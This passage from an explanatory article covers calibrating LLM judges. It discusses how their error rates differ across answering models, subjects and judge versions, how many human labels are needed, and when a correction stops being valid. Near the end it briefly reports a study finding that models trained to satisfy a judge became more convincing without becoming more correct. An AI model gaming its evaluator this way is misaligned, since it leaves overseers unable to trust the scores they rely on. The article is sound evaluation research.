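In biology, the judges' error rates differed between the two models mainly on right answers. Both judges accepted 75% of Gemma 3's right answers and 98% or 99% of Qwen's. They rejected only 35% to 55% of each model's wrong answers, and the differences between the models were within the margin of error.

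Fiedler doesn't establish the cause. One possible cause is that the judges were instructed to reject inaccurate or insufficient reasoning, while the labels depended only on the final answer. If Gemma 3 more often reached the right answer through poor reasoning, some of the rejections were justified. Self-preference is an unlikely explanation, since Gemma 4 31B rejected Gemma 3's right answers as often as Mistral Large did.

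Wrong answers can also be harder to spot when they come from a stronger model. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers without a reference answer. On mathematics, the specificity of Qwen 2.5 72B was 0.68 on answers from Llama 3.1 8B but 0.17 on those from the stronger Qwen 3 32B. The researchers compared only questions that every model had got wrong at least once, so the gap wasn't due to the models failing on different questions.

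They suggest that weaker models make visible slips, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger ones carry an early mistake consistently through an otherwise orderly solution. A language model that checked the answers found fewer surface errors in stronger models' answers, which supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

A mismatch this large would make a shared correction useless. Suppose the stronger model is right 60% of the time, the judge's sensitivity is 0.95 on both models, and the raw score is 90%. Correcting that score with the specificity measured on the weaker model gives 92%, which is 32 points too high.

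Judges trained specifically for grading have a similar weakness. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, found that judges trained on weaker models' answers became less accurate when they graded stronger models. Retraining them on stronger models' answers helped.

### Two diagnostics and their cost in labels

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, all with confidence intervals. If J is low, readers should be cautious about any corrected score. The team shouldn't use the same error rates for both models if the interval for the difference excludes zero, and the mathematics results show that doing so can be unsafe even when the interval includes zero.

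A judge's error rates can also differ between two models without a clear difference in J. On engineering questions, Mistral Large's sensitivity was 0.055 higher on Gemma 3's answers than on Qwen's, while its specificity was 0.159 lower. These differences partly cancel in J, so the gap is only 0.10 and its interval includes zero. They add up in the bias formula, because accepting more right answers and accepting more wrong ones both raise the score. The shared correction gave Gemma 3 a lead of 20.8 points, when its true lead was 1.2. Reporting the differences in sensitivity and specificity separately would have revealed the problem, since the interval for the difference in specificity clearly excluded zero.

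A more direct test is to apply the old correction to a small labelled sample of the new model's answers and check whether its average error is zero. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose this for judges that give numerical scores. In their experiment, a correction fitted to one system worked for three others but greatly overestimated the score of a fourth, which was deliberately unhelpful. When a system fails the test, they advise fitting a new correction or making no claim about that system's absolute score. Their reference labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows that the method can detect a mismatch with another model's grades, but not whether it can detect one with human grades.

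Measuring J for each model requires human labels for each model's answers, which removes most of the reduction in labelling that a shared correction offers. For the judge in the running example, 200 labelled answers, of which 160 are right, estimate J to within 0.16. Two such samples estimate the difference in J to within 0.22. Reducing that margin to 0.10 would take about 970 labels per model. With that many, the human labels alone would estimate the difference in accuracy to within about 3.6 points, so a team making a single comparison would not need a shared correction. The team would need fewer labels only in later comparisons, if the error rates prove stable and it keeps using the same judge and models.

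### When a check expires

A change of judge, prompt, answering model or kind of question calls for a new check, but not always for new human labels.

| What has changed | What to check | New human labels needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Answering model | A sample of the new model's answers | Yes |
| Subject or difficulty | A sample from the new questions | Yes |
| Judge version or prompt | The new judge's verdicts on the existing labelled answers | No, if those answers still resemble the ones being graded |
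| Answering model trained to satisfy the judge | Fresh answers at intervals during training | Yes, repeatedly |

Changing the subject can affect a judge's J as much as changing the model. On Qwen's answers, Mistral Large's J was 0.52 in mathematics and 0.18 in law. Within a subject, Zhou and colleagues found that judges rejected more correct answers as questions became harder, while specificity showed no consistent trend.

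In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) studied judges that report the probability that an answer is correct. Adjustments fitted on one kind of task did harm in 34% of transfers to another, compared with 9% for a simpler adjustment fitted to 16 labels from the new task. Most of the judges were small and each task had only 40 questions, so these rates are rough. They still suggest that a few labels from the new task can be more useful than a correction fitted on a different one.

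Training a model to satisfy a judge is particularly risky because it rewards errors the judge misses. Zhou (2026) found in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that such training could raise a judge's acceptance rate without improving the model's accuracy, while the judge's J fell close to zero.

Switching to a newer version of a judge can raise or lower scores. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared five pairs of older and newer judges on 977 Portuguese exam essays, and the average score changed in every case. On a 1,000-point scale, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite.

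*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) found similar changes when judges scored machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, and GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote comments specific to each one, so a reader of the comments alone might not have noticed that the scores had become almost useless. Rewording the prompt partly restored the variation in its scores, so prompt changes also need checking.

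Both studies concern quality scores, so the shifts may differ in size for factual verdicts. A newer version also doesn't necessarily judge better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found no reliable difference in accuracy between successive releases of MiniMax's M2 models.

Checking a new judge version takes little work if the team has kept its labelled answers. In Sunkavalli's data, scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would have detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, would have taken about 100 essays. Zhang and Yang suggest a check of about 200 judge calls, which also looks for changes in the order of the items and for scores bunched on one value. Teams replacing GPT-4o can make the same comparison while it is still available.

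A fixed labelled set can also help explain a sudden drop in a product's scores. The answers in the set never change, so if their scores move too, the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested a monitoring system based on this idea. When the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the system correctly identified the cause in all 60 runs. When the prompt became stricter, it did so in 110 of 120 runs. The statistical test has to allow for repeated checking, because an ordinary test applied after every new score raised false alarms in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

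An unchanged judge may miss more errors when it grades a new model's answers. A fixed set that contains only the old model's answers can't reveal this, because the judge's scores on it will stay the same. Detecting the problem requires human labels for the new model's answers.
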